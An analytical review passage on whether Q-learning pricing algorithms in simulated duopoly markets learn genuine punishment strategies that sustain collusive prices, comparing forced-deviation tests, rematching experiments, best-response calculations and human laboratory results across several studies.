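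In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, for example, an agent's table might hold 0 for undercutting because the agent has never tried it. Staying at the high price is worth 6.750. Constant undercutting would be worth 7.358 against a rival that never responds, but the agent won't learn this.

Agents can reach such a state by chance. If all Q-values start at zero, every firm may happen to charge the high price throughout the exploration phase, and Chica and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability of this. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so luck during exploration can decide which price the firms end up charging.

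The result shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. With two firms and 15 prices, the chance that both firms randomly pick one particular price in two successive periods is about 1 in 50,000. The agents in the standard simulation also try every price repeatedly in every situation, so they are more likely to have outdated estimates of undercutting than to have none.

Chica and colleagues describe three kinds of strategy that the learned tables can produce. In naive collusion, the firms charge the high price and do not punish an undercut. This is an equilibrium only if charging the high price is also an equilibrium in a single round, which is generally not true of a supracompetitive price. Grim trigger is subgame perfect if the firms are patient enough. Increasing-price strategies combine punishment with reward, and Chica and colleagues note that they resemble the price paths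 in simulations. So the same learning rule can produce high prices with or without punishment, depending on the numbers in the table when exploration ends.

### How people and algorithms retaliate

People in laboratory experiments also keep prices high and respond to undercutting, so their behavior can be compared with the algorithms'. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, trained Q-learning agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and compared them with people who played the same game. They read the algorithms' strategies from the Q-tables and estimated the people's strategies from their choices.

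When the payoff from cooperation was high and the game was likely to continue, grim trigger and tit-for-tat made up 83 to 95 percent of the estimated human strategies. The algorithms hardly ever learned grim trigger. They mostly learned tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, and a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round.

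The table translates these strategies into high and low prices. Each column gives the situation in the previous period:

| Strategy | Both high | Only the rival low | Only the agent low | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | low | low | low | low |
| Grim trigger | high | low | low | low |
| Tit-for-tat | high | low | high | low |
| Win-stay lose-shift | high | low | low | high |
| Win-shift lose-shift | low | low | low | high |

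All five strategies, including the one that never cooperates, respond to an undercut with a low price. They differ mainly in how a price war ends. Under grim trigger, it never ends. Under win-stay lose-shift, it ends once both players have charged the low price. Under tit-for-tat, it ends only if one player raises their price first and loses money for a round.

Tit-for-tat is also the only one of the five that treats a player's own undercut differently from the rival's. Players who use it retaliate against the rival's conduct, while win-stay lose-shift responds to a mismatch, whoever undercut. Retaliating in this way can lower a player's total payoff. In Kasberger and colleagues' game, suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 40 per round, the discount factor is 0.95 and both players use tit-for-tat. After one defection, a player who forgives it gets a discounted total of 800. A player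 who retaliates earns more in the next round but starts an endless alternation of defections, and gets about 630.

Win-shift lose-shift produces behavior that only looks like retaliation. Two agents that use it alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. If a researcher forces one to defect in a cooperative round, the other defects in the next round, but it would have done so anyway. Kasberger and colleagues trace the strategy to outdated estimates. Two agents that have been defecting may both try cooperating at about the same time and find it profitable, much as memoryless agents do when their value estimates are coupled. They then keep cooperating after mutual defection because their low estimate for defecting alone dates from an earlier stage of learning.

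The contrast between people and algorithms depends partly on how researchers train the algorithms. In Kasberger and colleagues' main experiment, each Q-learning algorithm faced the same partner throughout training, whereas people in the laboratory switched partners between games. When the algorithms also switched partners within larger groups, win-shift lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became their main cooperative strategy.

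Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared people and algorithms in a market with six prices, from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers buy from the cheapest firm and pay at most 4. Production costs nothing, and Werner uses a price of 1 as the competitive benchmark. Two competing Q-learning agents settled at an average price of 3.97. In 81 percent of simulations, their strategies made deviations unprofitable.

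Werner then chose one algorithm to play against people, looking for a strategy that was profitable, hard to exploit and able to recover from price wars. It had learned a form of win-stay lose-shift, which charges 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise almost always charges 1. The 100 best algorithms by Werner's measure had all learned this same strategy. This result reflects the measure as much as Q-learning, because the measure rewards recovery. Among all simulations with the chosen algorithm's settings, 39 percent of strategies were some version of win-stay lose-shift.

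Against a copy of itself, this algorithm loses nothing by retaliating, because both firms charge 1 and earn 30, while a firm that stayed at 4 would sell nothing. If a person undercuts to 3 and stays there, the algorithm still charges 1 and earns 60, although a price of 2 would also win all the customers and earn 120. The algorithm stopped learning before it faced any people, and it is applying a response it learned against opponents who usually cut their own prices in the next round, though an observer might take this for costly punishment.

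With three firms, price wars tend to last longer. Of the 100 best algorithms for that market, 53 punish for more than one period, and most of these punishments follow a price sequence that occurs in only one simulation. Werner concludes that such strategies are highly specific to the opponents an algorithm trained against.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) later tested the two-firm algorithm's punishment under harder conditions. In the same market, 200 people could choose whether to use the algorithm, while another 100 had no access to it. Everyone practised against it first. In one version, those who chose it handed over all pricing decisions for the whole game, and often faced a person who set prices by hand.

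Undercutting the algorithm earns a person less than cooperating with it. Over two rounds, cooperating earns 240 (120 + 120), while undercutting to 3 earns 210 (180, then 30 in the one-round price war that follows). Even so, in 44 of the 127 markets that paired a person with the algorithm, the person undercut it repeatedly. They charged 3, matched the algorithm's price of 1 so that it would return to 4, and then charged 3 again.

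People who did this consistently earned an average of 15 less per round than they would have by cooperating, while the algorithm's user earned 105 less. Normann and colleagues infer that these people wanted to do better than their opponent, and think misunderstanding is unlikely given the practice rounds and instructions. The algorithm's retaliation was punishment, since it made every undercut unprofitable, but it did not deter them. The frozen algorithm returned to 4 each time, whereas a person who was undercut every other round could stop doing so.

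In another version, the algorithm only recommended prices, and many people resisted carrying out its punishments. When it recommended a price of 1, they charged more in 32 to 43 percent of cases. This made the price wars longer, because the algorithm recommended 4 again only after both firms had charged 1. Punishment phases lasted 1.91 rounds on average, and 3.06 rounds when only one of the two firms used the algorithm. In some markets, the algorithm kept recommending punishment for as many as 21 rounds.

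## Price wars after price rises and without sight of the rival

In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, an agent that has settled on the high price can only cut its price. With 15 prices, most pairs of agents settle below the highest price, so a researcher can force one agent to raise its price instead of cutting it. If retaliation is meant to discourage undercutting, the rival has no reason to retaliate against a rise.

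### A price rise also starts a price war

In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that price rises led to aggressive price wars, as price cuts do, in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later got the same result in 960 of 1,024 pairs, with the rival cutting its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51 after the other agent raised its own to the monopoly price.

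The demand formula shows why a price war after a price rise is odd. When both agents charge 1.78, each earns 0.323. If agent 1 raises its price to 1.925 for one period, its own profit falls to 0.262, while agent 2's rises to 0.395 because some of agent 1's customers switch. Agent 2 therefore has no reason to deter the price rise.

Both agents would gain if agent 2 followed the price rise, each earning 0.3375 in every later period. The extra 0.0145 per period is worth about 0.28 in discounted profit, more than four times what agent 1 gave up by raising its price first. A price war after every rise prevents both agents from reaching higher profits this way.

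Current profit does not obviously explain the response either. If agent 1 stayed at 1.925, agent 2 would do best by charging about 1.66, which would earn it 0.412. Charging 1.51 would earn it only 0.383, less than staying at 1.78. Cutting that far makes sense in the short run only if agent 1 is about to drop its price too. In the maps that Calvano and colleagues drew, both agents moved to similar low prices from almost every starting point, which suggests that agent 1 usually is about to do so. The myopic best response to a price of 1.55 is about 1.51. Each agent's cut can then be a sensible response to the other's cut, but not to the price rise.

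### Agents that defend prices below Nash

Epivent and Lambin also found that agents may settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish deviations from them. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this happened when the list of allowed prices was shifted below the Nash price, and the agents then punished price rises towards it.

Suppose both agents charge 1.30 in the standard market. Each earns 0.146, compared with 0.223 at the Nash price. If one raises its price to 1.41, its profit immediately rises to 0.155 and its rival's to 0.176. A price war in response to the increase hurts both agents.

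The agents settled at low prices partly because the experimenters had removed the higher ones. Their retaliation is more informative, because it can make a deviation unprofitable, and so count as punishment, while protecting an outcome that neither firm should want to keep. Theory allows this: patient firms can sustain some outcomes worse than Nash, provided each still earns more than it could guarantee itself. Epivent and Lambin therefore describe the behaviour as "admissible in equilibrium". But a cartel that punished its members for moving towards more profitable prices would defeat its own purpose, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Epivent and Lambin know of no counterpart in documented human collusion.

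### The reply that grim trigger does the same

Calvano and colleagues discussed the price-rise result in their 2023 reply, when it had appeared only as a working paper. They regard the behaviour as genuine collusion, because even grim trigger punishes prices above the collusive one. But they concede that it seems "puzzling" that the algorithms learn to punish higher prices, since the algorithms have no analytical understanding of the market and learn purely by trial and error.

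A rule such as grim trigger, which responds to every departure from the settled prices, deters undercutting just as well as a rule that responds only to cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this and do not treat a response to a price rise as a refutation on its own.

However, grim trigger is a weaker guide to what agents would learn. A theorist can write a rule that punishes any departure because nobody departs in equilibrium, but exploring agents depart often. For a pair settled at about 1.78, 5 of the other 14 allowed prices are higher, so more than a third of an agent's random departures are rises. A rule that ignored rises would deter the same undercuts and avoid the price wars that follow rises. If the agents had learned their responses for their deterrent effect, they should have learned this more lenient rule.

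The way a Q-table stores experience offers an explanation that assumes less. Because the table stores prices without any order, rises and cuts lead to different rows, most of which hold fairly low prices. Once both agents drop their prices after any mismatch, neither gains by being the only one to stay high. The habit can then persist as easily in the rows for rises as in the rows for cuts, even if it has never deterred a price change.

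The agents retaliated against a forced price rise. This response alone does not distinguish a rule that enforces a high price from a pair of tables that drops to low prices after any disturbance. If the agents had let the rise pass, the test could have separated the two explanations.

### Agents that follow a rise

Other learning agents do distinguish the direction of a rival's move. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023, current version May 2026), Banerjee trained pairs of deep Q-networks in a market with the standard demand formula. Each agent's input includes whether its rival has recently cut, held or raised its price, and for how long. Each of its six possible moves sets a price relative to the rival's current one, such as matching it, undercutting it by one step or going one step above it.

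The agents settled at an average price of 1.646. Banerjee then changed the rival's price by two or three steps of 0.0786, held it there for five periods and recorded the agent's response. The agent generally raised its price after a rise and lowered it after a cut, which Banerjee interprets as accommodating rises and punishing cuts.

But a firm that maximises only current profit would also do both, because a higher rival price makes a higher price of its own worthwhile. The last column applies the demand formula to such a firm, starting from a rival price of 1.646:

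| Rival's move | Agent's change in price | Change in the myopic best response |
|---|---|---|
| Up three steps | +0.066 | +0.10 |
| Up two steps | +0.099 | +0.07 |
| Down two steps | −0.057 | −0.07 |
| Down three steps | −0.074 | −0.10 |

After price cuts, the agents reduced their prices slightly less than a firm with no interest in punishing would have. Banerjee has separate evidence of deterrence, since a forced three-step undercut from a high price lost money. The asymmetry adds little to that evidence, because a response that follows the direction of the price change may only be ordinary competition. A response that ignores direction is also hard to explain as deterrence.

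### A price war with one participant

In the experiments described so far, the rival could see the deviation. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Matteo Courthoud removed this information. Each agent's table has a row for each price the agent itself could have charged last period, and it leaves out the rival's price. Courthoud was testing Harrington's proposal, made for this simple setting, to prohibit pricing algorithms that condition on a rival's past prices. If agents need such information to collude, removing it should lower prices.

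Courthoud kept the standard learning rate, discount factor and exploration schedule, but allowed only five prices and set μ at 0.05 instead of 0.25. The lower μ makes customers switch much more readily to the cheaper product. Over 100 simulations, prices and profits still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level.

In the forced-deviation test, Courthoud made one agent charge the myopic best response for one period and then returned it to its own policy. The rival held its price throughout because nothing it could observe had changed. The deviator cut its price further over the next few periods before raising it again. Its profit rose in the period of the forced cut and then fell below the settled level. Courthoud calls this unusual price war self-punishment.

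An invented example shows how it can keep prices high. Suppose the five prices include 1.73, 1.50 and 1.02, and both agents have settled at 1.73. Each earns 0.364 per period, or 7.28 in discounted profit, by the demand formula with μ at 0.05.

1. Agent 1 tries 1.50 at random. It takes almost the whole market and earns 0.495.
2. Its next price comes from the row for "I charged 1.50", where 1.02 has the highest Q-value. It charges 1.02 and earns only 0.02, because the price barely covers the cost.
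3. The row for 1.02 sends it back to 1.73.
4. The Q-value of the original cut moves towards 0.495 + 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.95² × 7.28, or about 7.09. This is less than 7.28, so agent 1 goes on charging 1.73.

The cut looks bad only because of what agent 1 does afterwards. If it kept charging 1.50, the rival would never respond, and agent 1 would earn 0.495 in every period, a discounted total of 9.90. To find this out, it has to try 1.50 in two consecutive periods. When 2 percent of choices are random, it randomly picks 1.50 twice in a row about once in 62,500 periods. Courthoud likewise attributes the stability of the high prices to agents testing their strategies almost exclusively against one-period deviations late in training.

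Self-punishment of this kind can only happen if agent 1's Q-values are wrong. The rival's future prices do not depend on what agent 1 charges, so agent 1's best possible future profit is the same whichever row it is in. With accurate Q-values, it would therefore always value a cut that raises current profit above no cut. A small error can be enough to change this. In the example, the cut looks unprofitable if agent 1 values the row for 1.50 about 2 percent below what it would earn by returning directly to 1.73.

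Courthoud restarted one agent's exploration while keeping the other's table fixed. The retrained agent learned to earn more, which confirmed that the settled strategies could be exploited. Courthoud argues that the original behaviour is collusive by the letter of Harrington's definition, since a firm that departs from the high price suffers for it. But Harrington's account also requires one firm's conduct to affect its rivals' later conduct, and that link is absent. Calvano and colleagues call collusion spurious when an agent misses a chance to earn more.

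### Who causes the loss after a cut

The result shows that the usual calculation, which adds up the deviator's profits, can find a loss without proving that the rival caused it. Agents in the standard market also lower their own prices after a forced cut, to about 1.55 on average, so they might cause some of their losses themselves.

The demand formula suggests that the deviator loses profit because its rival cuts its price, and that the deviator's own cut limits the loss. In the period after the initial cut, a deviator charging 1.55 against a rival at 1.54 earns about 0.249, well below the settled profit of 0.323. If the rival had stayed at 1.78, the deviator would have earned 0.352 at the same price. Even the lowest allowed price, 1.43, earns 0.319 against a rival at 1.78, so an agent in the standard market could hardly lower its own profit by charging too little. Courthoud's agents could,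 because their products were so similar that undercutting by one step already won nearly every customer, and a further cut only reduced profit.

In the standard market, an agent that cuts its price does suffer a loss, and the rival's response causes it, as the punishment reading requires. But an agent that raises its price also suffers a loss, and the rival, following its table, need not respond differently in the two cases. Whether high prices depend on this loss is a separate question, and experiments with agents that cannot see each other provide some evidence on it.

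Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, varied both whether an agent could see its rival's prices and whether it kept the same rival. Four agents competed in pairs for 8,000 rounds, either with the same rival throughout or with rivals reshuffled at random after each episode. Each agent set its price using a small Q-table that sorted last period's prices into four ranges. Keeping the same rival raised the profit gain, averaged over training, by 0.27, with an increase in all twenty paired comparisons.

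A punishment scheme needs permanent partners, but the increase need not come from learned retaliation, because it also appeared where rivals' prices were hidden and agents could not respond to a cut. In that hidden condition, permanent partners still had a profit gain 0.52 higher than reshuffled ones at the end of training. Where agents could see their rivals' prices, the difference was by then no longer distinguishable from zero. Arslan and colleagues suspect that the value estimates of agents who keep meeting drift upwards together, as in Banchio and Mantegazza's model, but their tests of this gave mixed results.

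When prices are hidden, the rival can't retaliate. An agent may still punish itself, since the tables for that condition still have four rows, apparently one for each range of the agent's own last price. But self-punishment can't have been protecting most of these prices, because a check for profitable deviations flagged most of them.

Arslan and colleagues also measured how much of the rivals' retaliation, when prices were visible, went beyond ordinary competition. They calculated what a firm that maximised only current profit would have charged in response to the same sequence of prices from the deviator, and subtracted that firm's price cut from the rival's. Where the rival could detect the deviation, that firm's price cut accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment, and in one condition for more than all of it. Their test of whether keeping the same partner increased the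 remainder was inconclusive, and they had planned it with only about an even chance of detecting the effect. The split between hidden and visible prices was not part of their registered plan, and their training runs were far shorter than those of Calvano and colleagues. Their agents nevertheless kept prices up even when retaliation was impossible, in a market where longer-trained agents retaliate and make undercutting costly.

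## Tests on trained agents with learning switched off

Once two agents have stopped learning and exploring, each is a list of 225 prices. A computer can trace what the pair would do from every starting point and calculate the most an opponent could earn against either list. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did both for 1,024 trained pairs and concluded that the price war does not work as a punishment. Their measurements are clear, but several would be the same for agents that do punish each other.

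### Repeating the forced cut

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the standard market, 15 prices and learning rule, but they trained every pair for two million periods and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues had trained each pair without interruption until both policies stopped changing. To see whether these differences affected the results, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original training rules and repeated their tests.

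The usual price war followed one agent's forced price cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by 0.303 on average, from 1.775 to about the Nash price. In 1,006 pairs, prices returned to their earlier level or cycle, after 4.7 periods on average.

The cut lost money in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. It raised immediate profit by 0.035 and reduced later profit by 0.208. Calvano and colleagues report in their online appendix that the same kind of cut was unprofitable in 93.6 percent of cases. The two teams agree on what happens after a single cut but interpret it differently.

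### A single resting point

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed each pair of agents from all 225 states. In 914 pairs, every state led to the same attractor. When the researchers forced a price cut from five random starts per pair, the agents returned to exactly their earlier prices in 99.2 percent of 5,120 trials.

In the same test, pairs of tables filled with random values returned in 70.4 percent of trials. This is close to what chance alone would produce. If every state leads to a randomly chosen next state, two states picked at random end up at the same attractor about two thirds of the time. The trained pairs also returned faster than the random ones, in 5.1 periods instead of 14.1, and usually to higher prices.

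If every route ends in the same place, prices will come back after a cut, a rise or any other disturbance. The return therefore cannot show that the agents were responding to undercutting in particular. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right about this, and it weakens the best-known evidence for learned punishment. But they also argue that a quick return from anywhere is the mark of an attractor and not of a rule that deters. The two-price market that den Boer and colleagues studied provides counterexamples. In each row below, both agents use the same strategy and have a discount factor of 0.95:

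| Strategy | Number of attractors | Do high prices return after one cut? | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge the high price | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | Yes | No |
| Grim trigger | 2 | No | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | No | No |

Two win-stay lose-shift players have a single attractor, and each deters the other from undercutting. Two agents that always charge the high price also have a single attractor, but neither deters undercutting. Under grim trigger, the textbook punishment, high prices never return after an undercut. The number of attractors therefore does not show whether agents deter undercutting, which depends on the profits earned on the way to an attractor.

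The response also depended somewhat on the direction of the price change. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed Epivent and Lambin's finding that a price rise starts a price war, but the rival lowered its price less after a rise (to about 1.51) than after a cut (to about 1.47). Calvano and colleagues likewise note that, among pairs settled at 1.78, the average response was harshest after large cuts and milder after rises. These differences are small and do not show that the agents learned to treat undercutting as an offence.

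### How the agents answer different prices

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared each agent's pricing with ordinary competitive behaviour. They held the agent's own last price at its settled level and recorded the price it would charge next after each of the rival's 15 possible prices. They then measured how well the ordering of these prices matched that of the myopic best responses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average was 0.18, and individual agents ranged from −0.70 to 0.84.

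This comparison assumes that the rival will repeat its last price, which trained partners seldom do after a disturbance. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, both agents charged around 1.55 after almost any cut, so the best reply was about 1.51 regardless of the rival's previous price. An agent that always gave the best reply to its partner could therefore charge nearly the same price in every row except the settled one, which would hardly match the rising curve of myopic best responses. A good punishment rule could look just as flat. The weak match shows that the agents do not follow the myopic curve, but this is consistent with both punishment and competent play against this partner.

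A more informative test is whether each price is a best response to the partner's whole strategy. Calvano and colleagues show in their appendix that both agents pass this test in only about 5 to 30 percent of states, depending on the learning and exploration settings. Many of the off-path prices in the agents' tables are therefore suboptimal.

A table with 225 rows is large enough to hold a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such rules by hand in the same format. The first charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and a cooperative price otherwise. The second does the same but never returns to the cooperative price, because it treats its own last price as a sign that punishment has begun. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods, the first rule punished for five periods and the second punished permanently.

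The table can clearly represent punishment, but that does not make these rules a fair model of what successful agents should have learned. If two copies of the first rule play each other and one accidentally undercuts, the other responds with the Nash price, while the one that undercut has already returned to the cooperative price. They then swap roles every period, forever. The trained agents recover from the same accident in about five periods. Agents that explore at random need to be able to recover from such accidents, so it is not surprising that their tables differ from the handwritten ones.

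### Rivals the agents had never met

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested trained agents against a grim-trigger rival. They started both sides at a cooperative price so that the rival was not already punishing. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77 percent) had undercut the rival and lost its cooperation for good. Of the five agents they tested from pairs trained under the original rules, four did the same.

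Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. The design of the frozen tables makes this inevitable. A frozen agent's only input is last period's prices, so it cannot distinguish a grim-trigger rival from its training partner until the rival behaves differently, and it cannot revise its table afterwards.

The starting price makes the test harder still. Unless it matches the price the agent and its old partner had settled on, the agent begins in an off-path row, and such rows mostly hold low prices. An agent that would reliably punish its old partner for leaving 1.78 might well charge 1.78 or less if the test begins with both sides at 1.93, and the grim-trigger rival would count that as an undercut.

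The agents never resumed cooperation after triggering the punishment, but they had nothing to gain from doing so because the rival would charge the Nash price forever.

Like other tests on agents with learning switched off, this one does not show that the consequences of the agent's actions had no effect on what it learned. To test that, a researcher would let the agent keep learning against the grim-trigger rival and see whether it stopped undercutting.

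Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested every agent against nine scripted rivals. The agents' collusion index averaged 0.155, compared with 0.67 against their training partners. It was lowest, at 0.12, against a rival that always charged the Nash price, and highest, at 0.22, against one that always charged the monopoly price.

Low prices are reasonable against these two rivals, because an agent has no reason to keep its price high when its rival never responds. They would be a mistake only against rivals that would reward the agent for keeping its price high. An index of 0.22 corresponds to a price of about 1.57. By the demand formula, an agent that always charged this price against a constant monopoly price would earn about 0.40 per period, close to the maximum of 0.412 and well above the 0.3375 it would earn by cooperating.

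### A single cut loses, but a longer plan gains

In the forced-deviation test, the deviator returns to its old table immediately after deviating, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan against each frozen agent.

With the rival's table fixed, every price leads to a known next state. The highest discounted profit available from a state s then satisfies

V(s) = max over p of [ π(p, r(s)) + δ × V(p, r(s)) ]

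Here r(s) is the price the rival's table prescribes in state s, p is the agent's price, π is the agent's profit for the period, and (p, r(s)) is the next state. A computer can solve this for all 225 states together. The solution is an exact best response that fully accounts for the rival's retaliation.

Switching to this plan would have raised the agents' discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, with a median gain of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 93.7 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and in only one pair were both agents doing so. The average gain in the five pairs trained under the original rules was 10.4 percent.

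An invented example shows how a plan can pay when a single cut does not. A pair has settled at 1.78, where each agent earns a discounted total of 6.46. If agent 1 cuts to 1.58, agent 2 answers with 1.54, and agent 1's old table then takes it through an ordinary price war at a loss. But suppose that agent 2's table happens to hold 1.93 in two rows that the pair never visits: the row for "rival 1.58, own price 1.54" and the row for "rival 1.58, own price 1.93". If agent 1 simply stays at 1.58, its profits are:

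1. 0.355 in the period of the cut, while agent 2 is still at 1.78.
2. 0.246 in the next period, when agent 2 retaliates.
3. 0.405 in every later period, because agent 2 now charges 1.93 forever.

The discounted total is about 7.89, 22 percent more than agent 1 earned at the settled price. Agent 2's retaliation makes an ordinary price cut unprofitable, but agent 2's table has a gap that a persistent opponent can exploit.

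The size of the measured gains suggests that gaps like this matter. In a pair settled at 1.78, an agent could raise its profit by only about 10 percent by undercutting forever, even if its rival never responded. To gain 17.5 percent, it must get the rival to charge more than before, roughly 1.84 on average. Larger gains are possible when the two prices are unequal. An agent charging 1.85 against a rival's 1.70 earns 0.252 and could earn 0.321, or 27 percent more, by undercutting a rival that did not respond. The average gain of 17.5 percent could therefore combine simple undercutting, exploitation of odd rows, and plans that lead both agents to higher profits.

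Separating these also requires knowing how the rival fares. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, recorded results for both sides. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same market, with varied learning and exploration settings, and calculated the best response to each of the 1,000 frozen policies. Some policies lost heavily to an opponent playing this best response, while others still earned high profits because cooperating was the opponent's most profitable option. When only four prices were allowed, the policies fell into three clusters: competitive, collusive but exploitable, and collusive even against a best response.

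Some learned policies thus make cooperation the best response to them, at least from most starting points, although this is not visible in the larger study's averages. Luo and colleagues nevertheless found no evidence among their trained pairs of credible threats, which are responses that are also the best choice for the agent carrying them out. An agent may therefore keep its opponent cooperating by retaliating with a price that is not its own best choice.

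Whether a profitable plan rules out deterrence depends on which deviations count. For game theorists, one profitable plan is enough, because the pair is then not in equilibrium. But a Q-learner does not solve the equation above. Late in training, it mostly tries a single random price and then returns to its usual ones, which is close to what the forced-deviation test imitates. Retaliation turns most such cuts from profitable to unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may help to stabilise prices against these naive deviations, but their summary omits this and attributes the survival of high prices to agents never trying to deviate.

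### Two measures of missed profit

Calvano and colleagues also checked whether their agents played best responses, and got very different results. Both agents played a best response at their settled prices in 50.5 percent of sessions. The share was 67 percent among sessions with constant prices, 29 percent among those alternating between two pairs of prices, and 2.5 percent among those with longer cycles. The profit an agent missed by not playing a best response, which they call the Q-loss, averaged only 0.2 percent in settled play and 1.8 percent across all 225 states.

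Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two studies measured different things. They read the Q-loss as what an agent could gain by changing its price once and then returning to its table, whereas their own figure is the gain from the best complete plan. An agent can have no profitable single change at its settled prices and still have a profitable plan, because the plan can also improve on the table's choices in the states it reaches later. A profitable plan can be ruled out only if no single change is profitable in any of the 225 states.

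The original publications leave it unclear whether the Q-loss measures the gain from a complete plan or the value of a single change. In the appendix, Calvano and colleagues define it as the gap between an agent's actual payoff and the maximum it could get from a best response to its rival's final strategy. Taken literally, this is the gain from a complete plan. But in the article, they write that fixing the rival's strategy leaves "a system of linear equations" to solve. The equation for a best response is not linear, because it contains a maximum. It becomes linear only if the agent's own later prices are also fixed, for example at those in its table, and the calculation then gives the value of a single change.

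The studies' results could be consistent on the narrower reading, in which 1.8 percent is the gain from the best single change in an average state. The total gain from a plan is the discounted sum of the gains from its steps, where each step is valued as if the agent returned to its table immediately afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.95, the weights in this sum add up to 20, so a plan that gains 17.5 percent needs steps that gain about 0.9 percent each, and one that gains 10.4 percent needs steps that gain about 0.5 percent each. Both figures are below 1.8 percent, so plans of this size are possible. On the broader reading, 1.8 percent is the average gain from the best complete plan, and the studies' results would conflict.

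Differences in training can explain only part of this disagreement. The five pairs that followed the original stopping rule still left 10.4 percent unclaimed, about fifty times the 0.2 percent that Calvano and colleagues report, although five pairs is a small sample. Running both calculations on the same frozen tables could settle the matter, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not report the single-change version for their own pairs.

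For now, the low Q-loss is only weak support for Calvano and colleagues' conclusion that even a smart opponent could hardly exploit their agents, and Deng and colleagues' results count against that conclusion.

### Does retaliation belong to the agent or to the pair?

If each agent had learned a general rule for punishing undercutting, the rule might still work with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by pairing frozen agents from different training runs and averaging the prices they reached from all 225 starting states. Across 2,000 random matchings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and the corresponding price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53. A forced price cut led to no recognisable price war, because the new pairs had no high price to return to.

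Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had already found the same breakdown with 20 prices spread over a wider range. Their agents reached profit gains of 0.70 to 0.87 with their training partners, but about zero on average with new partners that had trained in an identical market. Letting the new pairs play for longer did not help. When Luo and colleagues re-paired frozen policies, most new pairs earned less than they would have at the Nash price.

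Calvano and colleagues also switched partners, but let the agents keep learning without exploration. The agents' profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose over tens of thousands of periods to not quite its earlier level. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that continued learning restored much of the lost profit. In all four studies, trained agents failed to keep their prices as high when first paired with a new partner.

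Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning each agent has adapted too closely to one partner. They compared two pairs that had settled on the same high price. One pair returned to that price from every state, while the other had several resting points. When the researchers matched an agent from one pair with an agent from the other, the new pairs also had several possible outcomes, none of them the original high price.

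Agents that each have a good punishment rule can still collapse in this way, because their rules can be incompatible. Suppose agent A charges 1.78 if both firms charged 1.78 or both charged 1.54 last period, and 1.54 otherwise. Agent B follows the same rule with 1.51 in place of 1.54. Each rule deters undercutting and recovers quickly when both firms use it. But if A plays B and either deviates from 1.78, A then charges 1.54 and B charges 1.51. They stay at those prices permanently, because A returns to 1.78 only after both charge 1.54, and B only after both charge 1.51.

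Agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price did no better with new partners, with an index of 0.138. This matters little because two agents that both originally charged 1.78 could keep doing so from the one state in which both have just charged that price, but they would need compatible ways of getting back to it from the other 224 states.

High prices that survived a change of partner would not have proved punishment either. Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained agents that could see only their own last price. With new partners, these agents did almost exactly as well as in training, including in the markets where they had learned high prices. But with learning switched off, an agent that cannot see its rival's prices charges the same sequence of prices against any partner. Its high prices survive because it cannot react to a rival, even to retaliate.

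Rematching shows that the trained agents' way of restoring high prices is specific to the pair. Agent 2's retaliation leads back to a price of 1.78 only because agent 1's table contains the matching steps. This would be true whether agent 2 learned to retaliate because of those steps or for an unrelated reason, so the test cannot show whether the retaliation was instrumental.

Training evidently taught the agents to charge low prices in most of the rows that settled play never visits, even though the exact price varies erratically from row to row. If those rows held random prices, the rematched pairs would charge about 1.70 on average, an index of 0.50. They actually averaged 1.53, which is much closer to the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso nonetheless describe the policy in those rows as effectively untrained and compare it to a random table.

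### Estimates that nothing corrects

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute their results to the agents' lack of recent practice off path. If they are right, spreading the same amount of practice over more situations should weaken coordination. They tested this by allowing more prices over the same range while keeping training at two million periods. The collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. With 100 or more prices, nearly every pair ended up at the same level.

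On the finest grids, with 200 prices, each table has 8 million entries, so two million updates can reach less than a third of them. An index of 0.23 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is also the best price against a rival that chooses at random. In Calvano and colleagues' setup, the table's starting values favour that price in every row. If these agents began with the same values, most of them were probably still following their starting tables, and the result is weak evidence of how trained agents keep prices up.

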